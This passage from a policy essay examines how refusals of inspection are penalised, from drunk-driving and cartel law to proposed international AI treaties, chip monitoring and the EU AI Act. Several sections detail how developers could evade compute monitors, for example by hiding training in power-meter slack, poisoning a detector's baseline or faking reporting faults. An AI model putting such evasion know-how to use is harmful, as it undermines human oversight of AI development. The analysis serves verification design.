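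Some states have closed this gap by making refusal a crime. In Minnesota, a first refusal is a more serious offence than driving just over the limit for the first time. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Supreme Court held that states may make it a crime to refuse a breath test after a lawful arrest, because police don't need a warrant to require one. States may not criminalise refusing a blood test unless police have a warrant, because the test pierces the skin and leaves police with a sample that could reveal more than alcohol. The Court did not question civil penalties for refusal, such as losing a licence.

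The distinction suggests that in arms inspection, the penalty for refusal should be heaviest for tests, such as wall swabs, that reveal little beyond what the inspectors are trying to find out.

### The company that deletes its messages

When European Commission officials suspect a cartel, they can inspect a company's offices unannounced. A company that obstructs them can be fined up to 1 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, compared with up to 10 per cent for the cartel itself. The Commission has to prove that the company obstructed the inspection intentionally or negligently. The company can object that the search went beyond its authorised subject or that a document was confidential legal advice, and it can appeal to the EU courts.

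During a 2006 inspection of the German energy company E.ON, European Commission officials sealed a room overnight and found the seal damaged in the morning. E.ON suggested that vibration or a cleaning product might have caused the damage. The Commission fined the company €38 million without showing that anyone had opened the door, and the courts upheld the fine.

In June 2024 the European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million, about 0.15 per cent of its turnover, because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. The Commission had halved the fine because the company admitted the deletion and helped the investigators. The maximum fine for taking part in a cartel would have been more than €1 billion for a company of that size.

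On these figures, a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €100 million for obstruction and €1 billion for the cartel. If it expects the maximum in each case, destroying evidence saves it money when doing so cuts the chance of a cartel finding by more than 10 percentage points. The low ceiling for obstruction is tolerable because obstruction rarely ends the investigation. National police can help officials to get in, technicians can often recover deleted files, and other members of the cartel may confess in return for leniency. The Commission can also add daily penalties until the company submits, and raise the cartel fine because of the obstruction.

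### The exporter that withholds its accounts

When a firm withholds evidence, trade authorities can use other information in its place. In an anti-dumping case, an importing country investigates whether a foreign firm is selling there at unfairly low prices and, if so, sets a duty to offset the difference. It needs the firm's sales and cost records, which it cannot seize abroad. If the firm withholds them, American law lets the Commerce Department use "facts otherwise available", and choose unfavourable ones if the firm did not cooperate to the best of its ability. Under World Trade Organization rules, too, a firm that withholds information may end up worse off than one that cooperates.

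Commerce must show that necessary information is missing and that the firm could have done more to supply it. A firm can answer that it never had the records, or that it explained its difficulties promptly and offered an alternative.

Suppose a firm's true figures would justify a duty of 40 per cent. The firm would withhold its accounts if the authority would otherwise assume an industry average of 25 per cent, but would hand them over if the authority would assume 60 per cent. The reasoning is the same as for a suspicious buyer who assumes the worst of a silent seller, with an official in the buyer's place. The threat works only if the assumed rate is worse than the true one, which creates pressure to set it very high. An American appeals court held in 2000 that the rate should be a reasonable estimate of the firm's real one, with some increase as a deterrent. In 2015 Congress decided that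 the Commerce Department no longer had to estimate what the rate would have been if the firm had cooperated.

In subsidy cases, the US Department of Commerce has repeatedly drawn adverse conclusions because the Chinese government did not fully answer questions about a state bank's export credits. The resulting duties fell on Chinese exporters, including some with evidence that their customers had never used the credits, and the US Court of International Trade repeatedly sent such decisions back to the department. Trade embargoes are open to the same objection, that the penalty falls on parties other than the one that refused.

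### Without a court or police

Each of these systems has a tribunal that can decide whether a refusal took place, even if the person accused of it objects. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented in some form. A government can therefore dispute for years whether it refused, as Russia did over New START.

Whether the authorities can use force matters even more. American police can often get a warrant and have a nurse draw a suspect's blood, and EU officials can have a locked door opened. A modest penalty is enough when the authorities can get the evidence anyway. Anti-doping testers cannot hold an athlete down and take blood, and their rules punish refusal as severely as deliberate doping. Arms inspectors cannot use force either, so a penalty modelled on the EU's 1 per cent would be far too low for them.

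Drug testers succeed because athletes want to compete, and sports bodies can keep them out of competition without anyone else's help. A customs authority similarly controls its own border. The nearest equivalents in arms control are benefits that other governments control, such as nuclear fuel, sensitive technology or a vote in the treaty body. Those governments can withdraw the benefits without needing access to the site, but North Korea had few such benefits to lose when it turned inspectors away in 1993.

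## What inspectors would need to see under an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify any future agreement between governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A penalty for turning inspectors away would work only if the agreement specified what inspectors were entitled to see. This is harder to specify for AI than for missiles or nerve agents.

The most capable AI models are computer programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in a training run, in which computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the finished model. Training takes place on AI chips, which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres.

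Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites an American executive order that for a time required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in a common training format. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of these chips would need about 93 days to reach the reporting threshold. Newer chips would take less time.

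### Rules and the evidence for them

An agreement could contain several kinds of rule, and each would require different evidence.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | How a developer might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of operations | How much computation each run used | Split one large run into several small ones |
| Developers declare large runs in advance | That every large run was declared | Record training as work for customers |
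| Developers test models for dangerous abilities before wide release | That the tested model is the one in use | Submit a safer model for the test |
| No further training or wide use of a model that fails | That nobody is still training or running it | Continue in an undeclared data centre |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, argues that much of the work is the same for all such rules. Inspectors have to find out which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the rule requires.

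Baker and colleagues adapted their plan from the IAEA's. Developers would declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would check that the declared work took place, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large groups of chips went undeclared. A cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation with three of them and a 20 per cent chance with the fourth, their chance of catching the cheat is about 20 per cent.

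Even a rule that does not mention computation requires inspectors to search for hidden chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives the example of a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model internally. The company could evade the delay by running the model on machines that nobody monitors.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six "layers". Each could in principle cover all four checks, so the others might still catch a violation if one failed.

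| Layer | What goes in and what comes out | What else it could reveal | How a cheat could defeat it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's record of its work; a signed report | Code and weights, if the security fails | Steal the chip's secret key, or plant a flaw during manufacture | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably hack them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips; a match or mismatch with the declaration | Weights and users' data | Tamper with the tap or disguise the data | Strongest versions need new hardware |
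| Sensors outside the chip | Power use and samples of declared work; whether the totals agree | How busy a site is, and the code in the samples | Do hidden work that uses little energy | Small tests in 2026 |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know; an allegation | Any secret an employee knows | Use a few loyal people | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Employees' answers; inconsistencies | Unrelated secrets | Train employees to lie | Could start soon |
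| National intelligence | Intercepts, agents and other sources; a private assessment | Potentially anything | Conceal the work, or dispute the evidence | In use for other purposes |

The layers that depend on people are the easiest to set up, but nobody knows how well they would work. A run that uses thousands of chips for months probably involves many employees, any of whom might talk. But a small team could secretly run a copied model, which is partly why Baker and colleagues limit their plan to large-scale work.

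They also warn that a device that can block forbidden work could let one government switch off another's computers, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start with how to locate AI chips. They would track the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a developer could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings.

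The simplest method is for inspectors to visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. This could begin immediately and needs no access to the developer's software, but it reveals the size and layout of the site. It also fails if smugglers divert chips before anyone counts them.

Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world. If a reply comes back within 2 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 300 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Inspectors would learn only the chip's general area. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in another machine near the server and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on this method.

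Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with advocates of an international slowdown, who estimate that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The advocates also expect monitoring equipment to add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. If they are right, a secret project would struggle to keep up with declared projects, but it could still break a fixed limit on training.

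### Showing that nothing large is running

Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for each chip's working hours, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. The developer declares the jobs it has run, inspectors verify them, and the developer then shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such accounts might contain. A company would automatically log each job's user, chip type, time and chip-hours, and publish an audited summary, perhaps every two weeks. The summary would include an estimate of idle chips and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version is not robust against cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.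 That figure is an estimate for a proposed system.

An obvious way to hide computing work is to report it as idle time. In one of Dean and Larsen's sample disclosures, a company reports 7 per cent of its computing power as idle. For a company with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to 7,000 chips sitting unused.

An auditor could check the declared jobs by repeating a sample of them on a computer that both sides trust. Matching results would be strong evidence, but the developer would have to hand over code and data, and Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computer "a tall order".

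They are more hopeful about limiting how much data the cables between groups of chips can carry. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow only a narrow connection to the outside. This would reveal nothing about the code and need only small changes to existing technology. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication.

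### What power readings can detect

A power meter outside the chip is harder for the operator to falsify than the chip's own records. But Kimpson and colleagues show that inspectors can infer little from a meter alone about how much computation took place, because the operator can change how much energy each operation uses, for instance by choosing a different number format or a lower voltage.

Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, and operations of that kind normally use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy each. The operator completes them using 100 units, but inspectors have to accept any reading up to 150. The spare 50 units can power 100 hidden operations that use half a unit each, if the machine has time to run them.

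Kimpson and colleagues measured A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because capacity is measured for the declared type of work, and hidden work can use a faster number format. This upper limit is deliberately pessimistic, but one way of scheduling the work hid at least 41 per cent. The limit fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors could also repeat the declared work under observed conditions and other restrictions applied.

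In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, hidden work at 41 per cent of capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in about three months, as fast as the declared run, while at 5.9 per cent it would take about 21 months. These figures are rough extrapolations from the measurements, and some hidden operations might be too imprecise for training, but a power meter alone could clearly miss a very large run.

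Power readings are more useful for identifying the type of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained his detector only on permitted work, which in this test meant answering users or sitting idle. It raised an alarm when at least three of five successive readings did not match the permitted patterns.

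Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the permitted work. The detector caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. He also summarises two other studies from 2026, in which detectors learned to recognise examples of training instead. These detectors were about 97 and 98 per cent accurate in ordinary use, but their detection rate fell below 50 per cent against some unfamiliar disguises. In one study, an additional test restored the rate to at least 98 per cent.

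Kimpson's result is promising, but it comes from one chip and a very small model, and he did not test an operator who keeps adjusting its disguise to fool the detector. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would also produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, although that rate is based on a single false alarm, which is too few to establish it. Inspectors looking for runs that last weeks could wait for hours of suspicious readings before acting, which should remove many of these alarms.

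### Testing the right model

Scher and Thiergart's third goal is to make sure safety tests are authentic. A developer might submit a harmless model for testing and then release a different one. The developer may also refuse to give outsiders the model's weights, and the testers may not want to reveal their questions in advance.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could meet both concerns. The two sides agree on a program, which runs in a sealed part of the chip on data that neither can see and releases only the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, but existing versions are probably not secure enough against a determined state. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building similar software that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chip is training a model,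 according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves mathematically which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on a model with 400 billion weights. The proof for a request of about a thousand words or word fragments was roughly 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally. If inspectors demanded proof for one answer in 1,000, chosen after the answers were produced, total chip time would rise by about 7 per cent.

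FlashProve does not yet fit the way companies normally run their models. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers produced by the usual method exactly matched what the proof system required, so an honest company could fail the check. A valid proof also covers only a single answer. It does not show that the developer is not running another model elsewhere, or that the safety tests were adequate.

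Most of these technical methods are years from routine use. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. In the 2026 review *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a ban on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Such a shutdown would be easy to verify but extremely costly, because the same data centres also serve customers.

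### Evidence that disappears

Nuclear inspectors can often measure a forbidden object directly. Under the INF Treaty, they used neutron detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which had the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). A model's weights give off no comparable signal. Finding a chip also proves very little, because the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.

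Uranium is difficult to clean up. Samples that inspectors took in Syria in 2024 still contained it, 17 years after Israel bombed the reactor. By contrast, an operator could send the 400 billion weights in the FlashProve test to another country in about 16 seconds. They take up about 200 gigabytes in the compressed form that Anthropic used, and connections of 100 gigabits a second are common in data centres. If the operator has encrypted its files, it can make them unreadable even faster by destroying the key.

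The time limits in older agreements would therefore be far too long for digital records. A state can keep chemical weapons inspectors out for up to five days after the first warning, and Iran's agreement allowed 24 days. A large training run would still leave some evidence, such as electricity bills, thousands of chips and the staff's memories. But inspectors who arrived late might be able to show only that the chips had been in use.

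Models are also hard to account for because they can be copied. An inventory can show that plutonium was stolen, but not that a model was copied, since the original stays in place. This is one reason to count chip-hours instead of models, since each chip provides at most 24 a day and each chip-hour can be used only once.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) objects that counting and capping suit weapons but not a general-purpose technology like AI. NIPP is right that chip-hours are a poor measure of danger, because better training methods let developers achieve more with the same number of chips. A limit on computation would need regular revision, but inspectors could still check whether states were keeping to it.

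Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that inspectors must detect a forbidden training run before the developer has finished and copied the model, because after that it is too late to prevent the result. He therefore wants monitoring to continue throughout training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

### Better monitoring and better spying

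Such monitoring would collect much information unrelated to compliance. The conflict between transparency and security also arises with other weapons, but Daley argues that with AI, each attempt to solve one part of it can make another part worse.

He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, a monitor might look at the number of chips, how they are connected and how much data passes between them. From the same information, the monitor could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even weekly totals might reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what better software could extract from the same data years later.

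A government that fears such spying will provide less data. The other side then becomes less certain about compliance, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. That demand strengthens the fear of spying. Advances in AI speed up the cycle because they help monitors find both violations and secrets.

Daley's remedy is filterability, his term for separating evidence of compliance from everything else the monitor could learn. A sealed device in a data centre might report every two weeks whether training had stayed below the limit, without releasing its detailed readings. The inspected state could check what the device had collected, stored and sent. Independent experts would try to extract secrets from it before installation.

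The power experiments give some support to Daley's argument. The tightest limit on hidden work depended on repeating the declared work, which requires access to more of the developer's secrets. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic field, so a sensor's raw readings would be worth stealing.

A sealed device would solve this only if both governments trusted it. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown filterability would work against a hostile state, and it would not restrain national intelligence agencies. The conflict is less severe for some methods. Narrow cables between groups of chips, for example, would reveal very little about what the chips were doing.

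### When a report does not arrive

Under older agreements, a refusal usually involves a person, such as a guard who shuts a gate or an official who withholds a visa. With automatic monitoring, someone may refuse by disconnecting the monitor, and the missing report that results may look the same as one caused by a failed cable.

Suppose an agreement requires each of 100,000 chips to send one report a day, and accidents destroy 1 report in 10,000. An average of ten reports will go missing each day even if nobody cheats. If the agreement treated each missing report as a refusal, an honest operator would be in breach almost every day.

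The rule therefore needs a daily threshold for missing reports. If faults occur independently, an honest operator would lose more than 20 reports in a day about once every 21 months, and more than 25 about once every 150 years. A threshold of 20 would let a cheat hide very little computation. Twenty chips that sent no reports all year would provide about 175,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1 per cent of what the 10²⁶-operation run in the earlier example required.

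Real faults often occur together, however. A broken network switch might stop reports from 1,000 chips at once until someone replaced it. The operator needs time for repairs, perhaps three days, during which 1,000 chips could do only about 0.03 per cent of the forbidden run. A separate power meter could show whether the chips were running. After three days, the operator would have to restore the reports or let an inspector confirm that the chips were switched off. If it did neither, that would count as a refusal with a clear date.

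The agreement would also have to limit the total time that chips can go unmonitored. Otherwise, an operator could blame a different fault every three days and keep 1,000 chips unmonitored all year, enough for about 4 per cent of the run. Anti-doping rules deal with a similar problem by counting an athlete's missed tests over 12 months.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define failure to cooperate as a procedural violation. They propose increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification and a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the chips or a partial penalty. This approach would suit missing reports, since most will have innocent causes.

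A report can also be worthless even if it arrives on time. Kimpson's detector learned what permitted work looked like from recordings made on the operator's chip. When he added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms. An operator who did this deliberately would defeat the purpose of the inspection, which is a form of refusal even though no report is missing. Baker and colleagues have suggested making the recordings on the inspectors' chips, but this works only if different chips produce similar readings for the same work.

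## Refused access under AI agreements and AI law

No arms control treaty in force gives inspectors the right to check a country's AI development. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). IFP, an American policy research group, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. But a dialogue does not oblige either government to admit inspectors.

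So far, only draft treaties, laws on companies and voluntary promises deal with refused access to AI. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre in Sweden, compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. The most detailed draft treaty is already such a hybrid and borrows its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

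### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

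The draft limits computation rather than capabilities because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs above 10²² need advance approval. The ceiling is deliberately low and would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

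Governments would also have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to monitoring. A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate this work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body.

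### Requesting a challenge inspection

Under Article X, any party with credible information can request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. If the United States suspected that an unmarked warehouse in China contained several thousand undeclared chips, China could block the inspection by withholding its consent. China would not have refused an inspection, because the duty to grant access begins only when the Council calls for one.

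Stopping an inspection takes 31 of 41 Council members under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only one of two members under the MIRI draft. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or that of an ally. The rule would work as intended only against a country that neither of them wanted to protect.

If the Council agrees, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

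The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The technical body would help the parties keep lists of acceptable people, which should prevent some disputes. But unlike START, which allowed objections only for specific reasons, Article X does not limit the grounds for rejecting an inspector, so a government could delay an inspection by objecting to the team.

### What follows if the gate stays shut

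Suppose instead that the Council orders an inspection in a smaller country and guards turn the team away. The country has broken Article X, under which access "must be granted", but no penalty follows automatically.

Article XI allows the Council to respond if it "determines there was a violation of the Agreement". The Council can order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend forcible measures. Refusing an inspection would count as a violation, so the Council could punish it without proving that anyone had trained a forbidden model. But the decision again requires consensus, so if the United States or China refused an inspection, it would have to agree to its own punishment.

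Article X of the draft states that mistreating a whistleblower is a violation, subject to the Council's list of penalties. The draft has no such sentence for barring an inspection team, although adding one would be easy.

Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government can take them without the Council's approval, normally after trying sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It needs credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of Articles I, IV, V, VI, VII or VIII, which cover the basic ban, training, chips and research. The list does not include Article X.

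Despite the omission, a refusal arguably breaks Article I, which obliges every party to carry out all the agreement's "verification arrangements". Even so, Article XII requires evidence of activities aimed at developing superintelligence, and keeping inspectors out of a warehouse is not in itself such an activity. The refusal could at most support other evidence, such as satellite images of new power lines.

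The draft contains one presumption like those in the Geneva Protocol of 1924. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The accuser doesn't have to prove what the developer intended, but must still prove that the training happened, which is what the inspectors were sent to find out.

### Stronger rules for declared sites

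The draft is much stricter about chips that a government has already declared. A run of more than 10²² operations cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have each approved it in writing. The technical body can refuse permission if the developer does not give it enough access to the training data. If the body cannot confirm that a cluster is complying, the operator must switch it off. A factory whose chips nobody can track must stop making them.

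These are procedural triggers that, like the IAEA's finding that it is "not able to verify", do not require proof of a forbidden act. Their consequence is more immediate than that of the IAEA's finding because the developer loses the use of its chips. The United States or China could still veto an order to close its own data centre, but neither could force the other's inspector to approve a new run.

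As a result, the draft is hardest on a government that declares its chips and then obstructs the monitors. A government that never declares its chips and keeps inspectors out of the building faces no automatic penalty. The second case is more suspicious and deserves at least as firm a response.

### Why the authors gave two countries a veto

Scher and colleagues argue that decisions should reflect who holds power over AI, that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that a small Council can revise the rules quickly. They expect both countries to trust their own intelligence agencies more than an international inspectorate. Under their draft, each would therefore run its own verification effort and also receive everything the technical body learns.

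Their argument about power is realistic, because a rule that let a majority of small states send inspectors into the Pentagon's data centres would probably keep the United States out of the agreement. But they also call challenge inspections a "critical function", because each side will otherwise fear that the other is cheating. Under the consensus rule, neither side could use a challenge inspection to check the other.

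The draft explicitly permits force, on the reasoning that deterrence works better when governments know what to expect. Article XII also requires force to be a last resort and lets the Council review each action afterwards. That review also needs consensus, so a Council member that bombed the wrong building could block criticism of itself.

Early public criticism of the draft dealt mainly with its ban on research, its withdrawal terms and its low limit on unmonitored chips. Some critics feared that the research ban would slow work on making AI safe. The consequences of refusing inspectors attracted little attention. They may have seemed a matter of detail, since the draft is meant as an illustration and leaves many procedures to annexes that negotiators would write later.

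The rule does not seem to have changed since. In MIRI's later, shorter *Summary*, the Council still approves challenge inspections and acts by unanimous consensus. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper in conference proceedings in July with the same title and abstract.

In a separate post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI describes responses that escalate from sanctions to sabotage and then to seizing chips. It cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with governments that pursue dangerous technology, though neither case shows a reliable way to get inspectors in. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, a point conceded in the commentary on the draft.

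### How much a developer can do in 24 hours

The 24-hour deadline may be too long for computers, even though it is shorter than the five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention can allow. An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. At about 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 100,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a day, more than three times the draft's ceiling for a training run.

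| Chips at the site | Operations in 24 hours | Time to reach 10²⁴ | How easily others could find the site, according to the draft's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²² | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.9 days | Probably fairly easily |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 hours | Easily |

With 100,000 chips, a government could start a run when the Council called for the inspection and pass the limit before the team arrived. It is unlikely to hide a site that large, though, because other countries would notice the buildings and electricity use. The greater danger is that a government with a large declared site throws out the monitors and trains openly. A secret site of 1,000 chips would need about a month for the same run, so a day's delay would matter much less.

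Passing the ceiling would not in itself be a disaster either, since companies have already trained larger models. The same 100,000 chips would need another four weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the former American reporting rule. But a government that had secretly trained for a month could use the last day to finish the run and send the model abroad by cable, which officials searching lorries for chips at the gate would not see.

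The delay would also be longer than a day. The 24 hours start only when the Council calls for the inspection, and Article X sets no deadline for that decision. A government might first use the dispute procedure in Article XI, which gives the suspected country five days to explain itself. If the government then requested an inspection and the Council agreed at once, the suspected country would have six days' warning. Even 10,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time.

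### Other proposals

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler agreement in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main rule bans training AI with more than an agreed amount of computation. It calls for further negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban, so the consequences of refusing that agency's inspectors would depend largely on those talks.

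The agreement that Daley imagines between the United States and China permits training runs above a threshold, without a cap, but only if the developer declares them and allows monitoring. Refusing monitoring therefore has consequences even without a separate penalty clause. Continuing the run without monitors is itself a violation, and the other government does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

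It would still have to show that a large run was under way, which is hard if the developer never declared it. Daley also doubts that a country would accept such a rule if it expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting, decisive advantage. Warning its rival would mean giving up part of that advantage.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major American and Chinese AI companies. It appeared a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' message.

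Permanent auditors would make some refusals easier to prove. To shut out an auditor who had worked there for months, a company would have to cancel a pass or close an account, which would create a dated record. The auditor would also know what normal work looked like and might notice if a team moved to another building. But comprehensive access would expose far more secrets than counting chips, and it would not reveal a military project outside the companies.

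Legal scholars have begun to propose their own models. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that outsiders can verify and independent auditors can check the constraints on developing and releasing advanced AI.

### A fine for withholding a model

The European Union already has a law that punishes refusing access to AI, the AI Act of 2024. It covers companies that offer general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, on the European market. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a company's technical documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline.

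If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. The Commission can also do so to investigate serious risks across the EU, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not give the evaluators power to search a data centre.

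Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently withholds documents, gives misleading answers, or denies access to its model. The Commission does not have to show that the model is unsafe or that the company has broken any other rule. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

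Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for refusing the Commission access to a general-purpose AI model is the same as for breaking the Act's main rules on these models. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million either way. Unlike in EU cartel cases, it cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding the evidence, although the Commission can set a lower fine for a brief refusal than for a serious breach.

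A fine of €300 million might not deter a company that expects to earn billions from the model. Article 93 gives the Commission a stronger power, to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious concern. A company can therefore delay such a request by blocking the evaluation.

The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge it by. The Act's scope also limits its value as a template for arms control. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, or research on a model before the company puts it on the market. A company could train a dangerous model for its own use and remain largely beyond these powers. Like an anti-doping agency, the Commission has leverage only over those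 who want to compete, in this case companies that want to sell in the EU.

### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If a company denied its auditor access, the government could criticise the company or press Congress for a law, but could not fine it under the accord.

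Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to host outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

Under a voluntary arrangement, companies can give evaluators access immediately, and evaluators can learn which documents and systems they need before anyone writes a law. A public promise of access also makes a later refusal embarrassing. But embarrassment is a weak penalty when the evaluators' report would be more embarrassing than the refusal, so a company that expects a bad report has the most reason to end the arrangement.

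### Choices for a treaty drafter

A drafter who wanted refusal to have consequences could keep most of the MIRI text and change who can order an inspection. The consensus rule protects the two strongest members from harassment and makes them more likely to sign, but it also lets either one block an inquiry into its own cheating. The treaty could instead let the United States and China each demand a fixed number of inspections without the other's consent, as New START did for the United States and Russia. If each could demand ten a year, neither could block all scrutiny, and the number of visits would still be limited.

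The objection to letting a rival call inspections is that it would use its ten visits on the most secret military sites. It might also find nothing. If one of 200 suspect buildings held the chips, ten random visits would have only a 5 per cent chance of reaching it. The technical body could call inspections instead. It would have less interest in spying, but it would rely on the same governments for intelligence, and the Council could dismiss its head.

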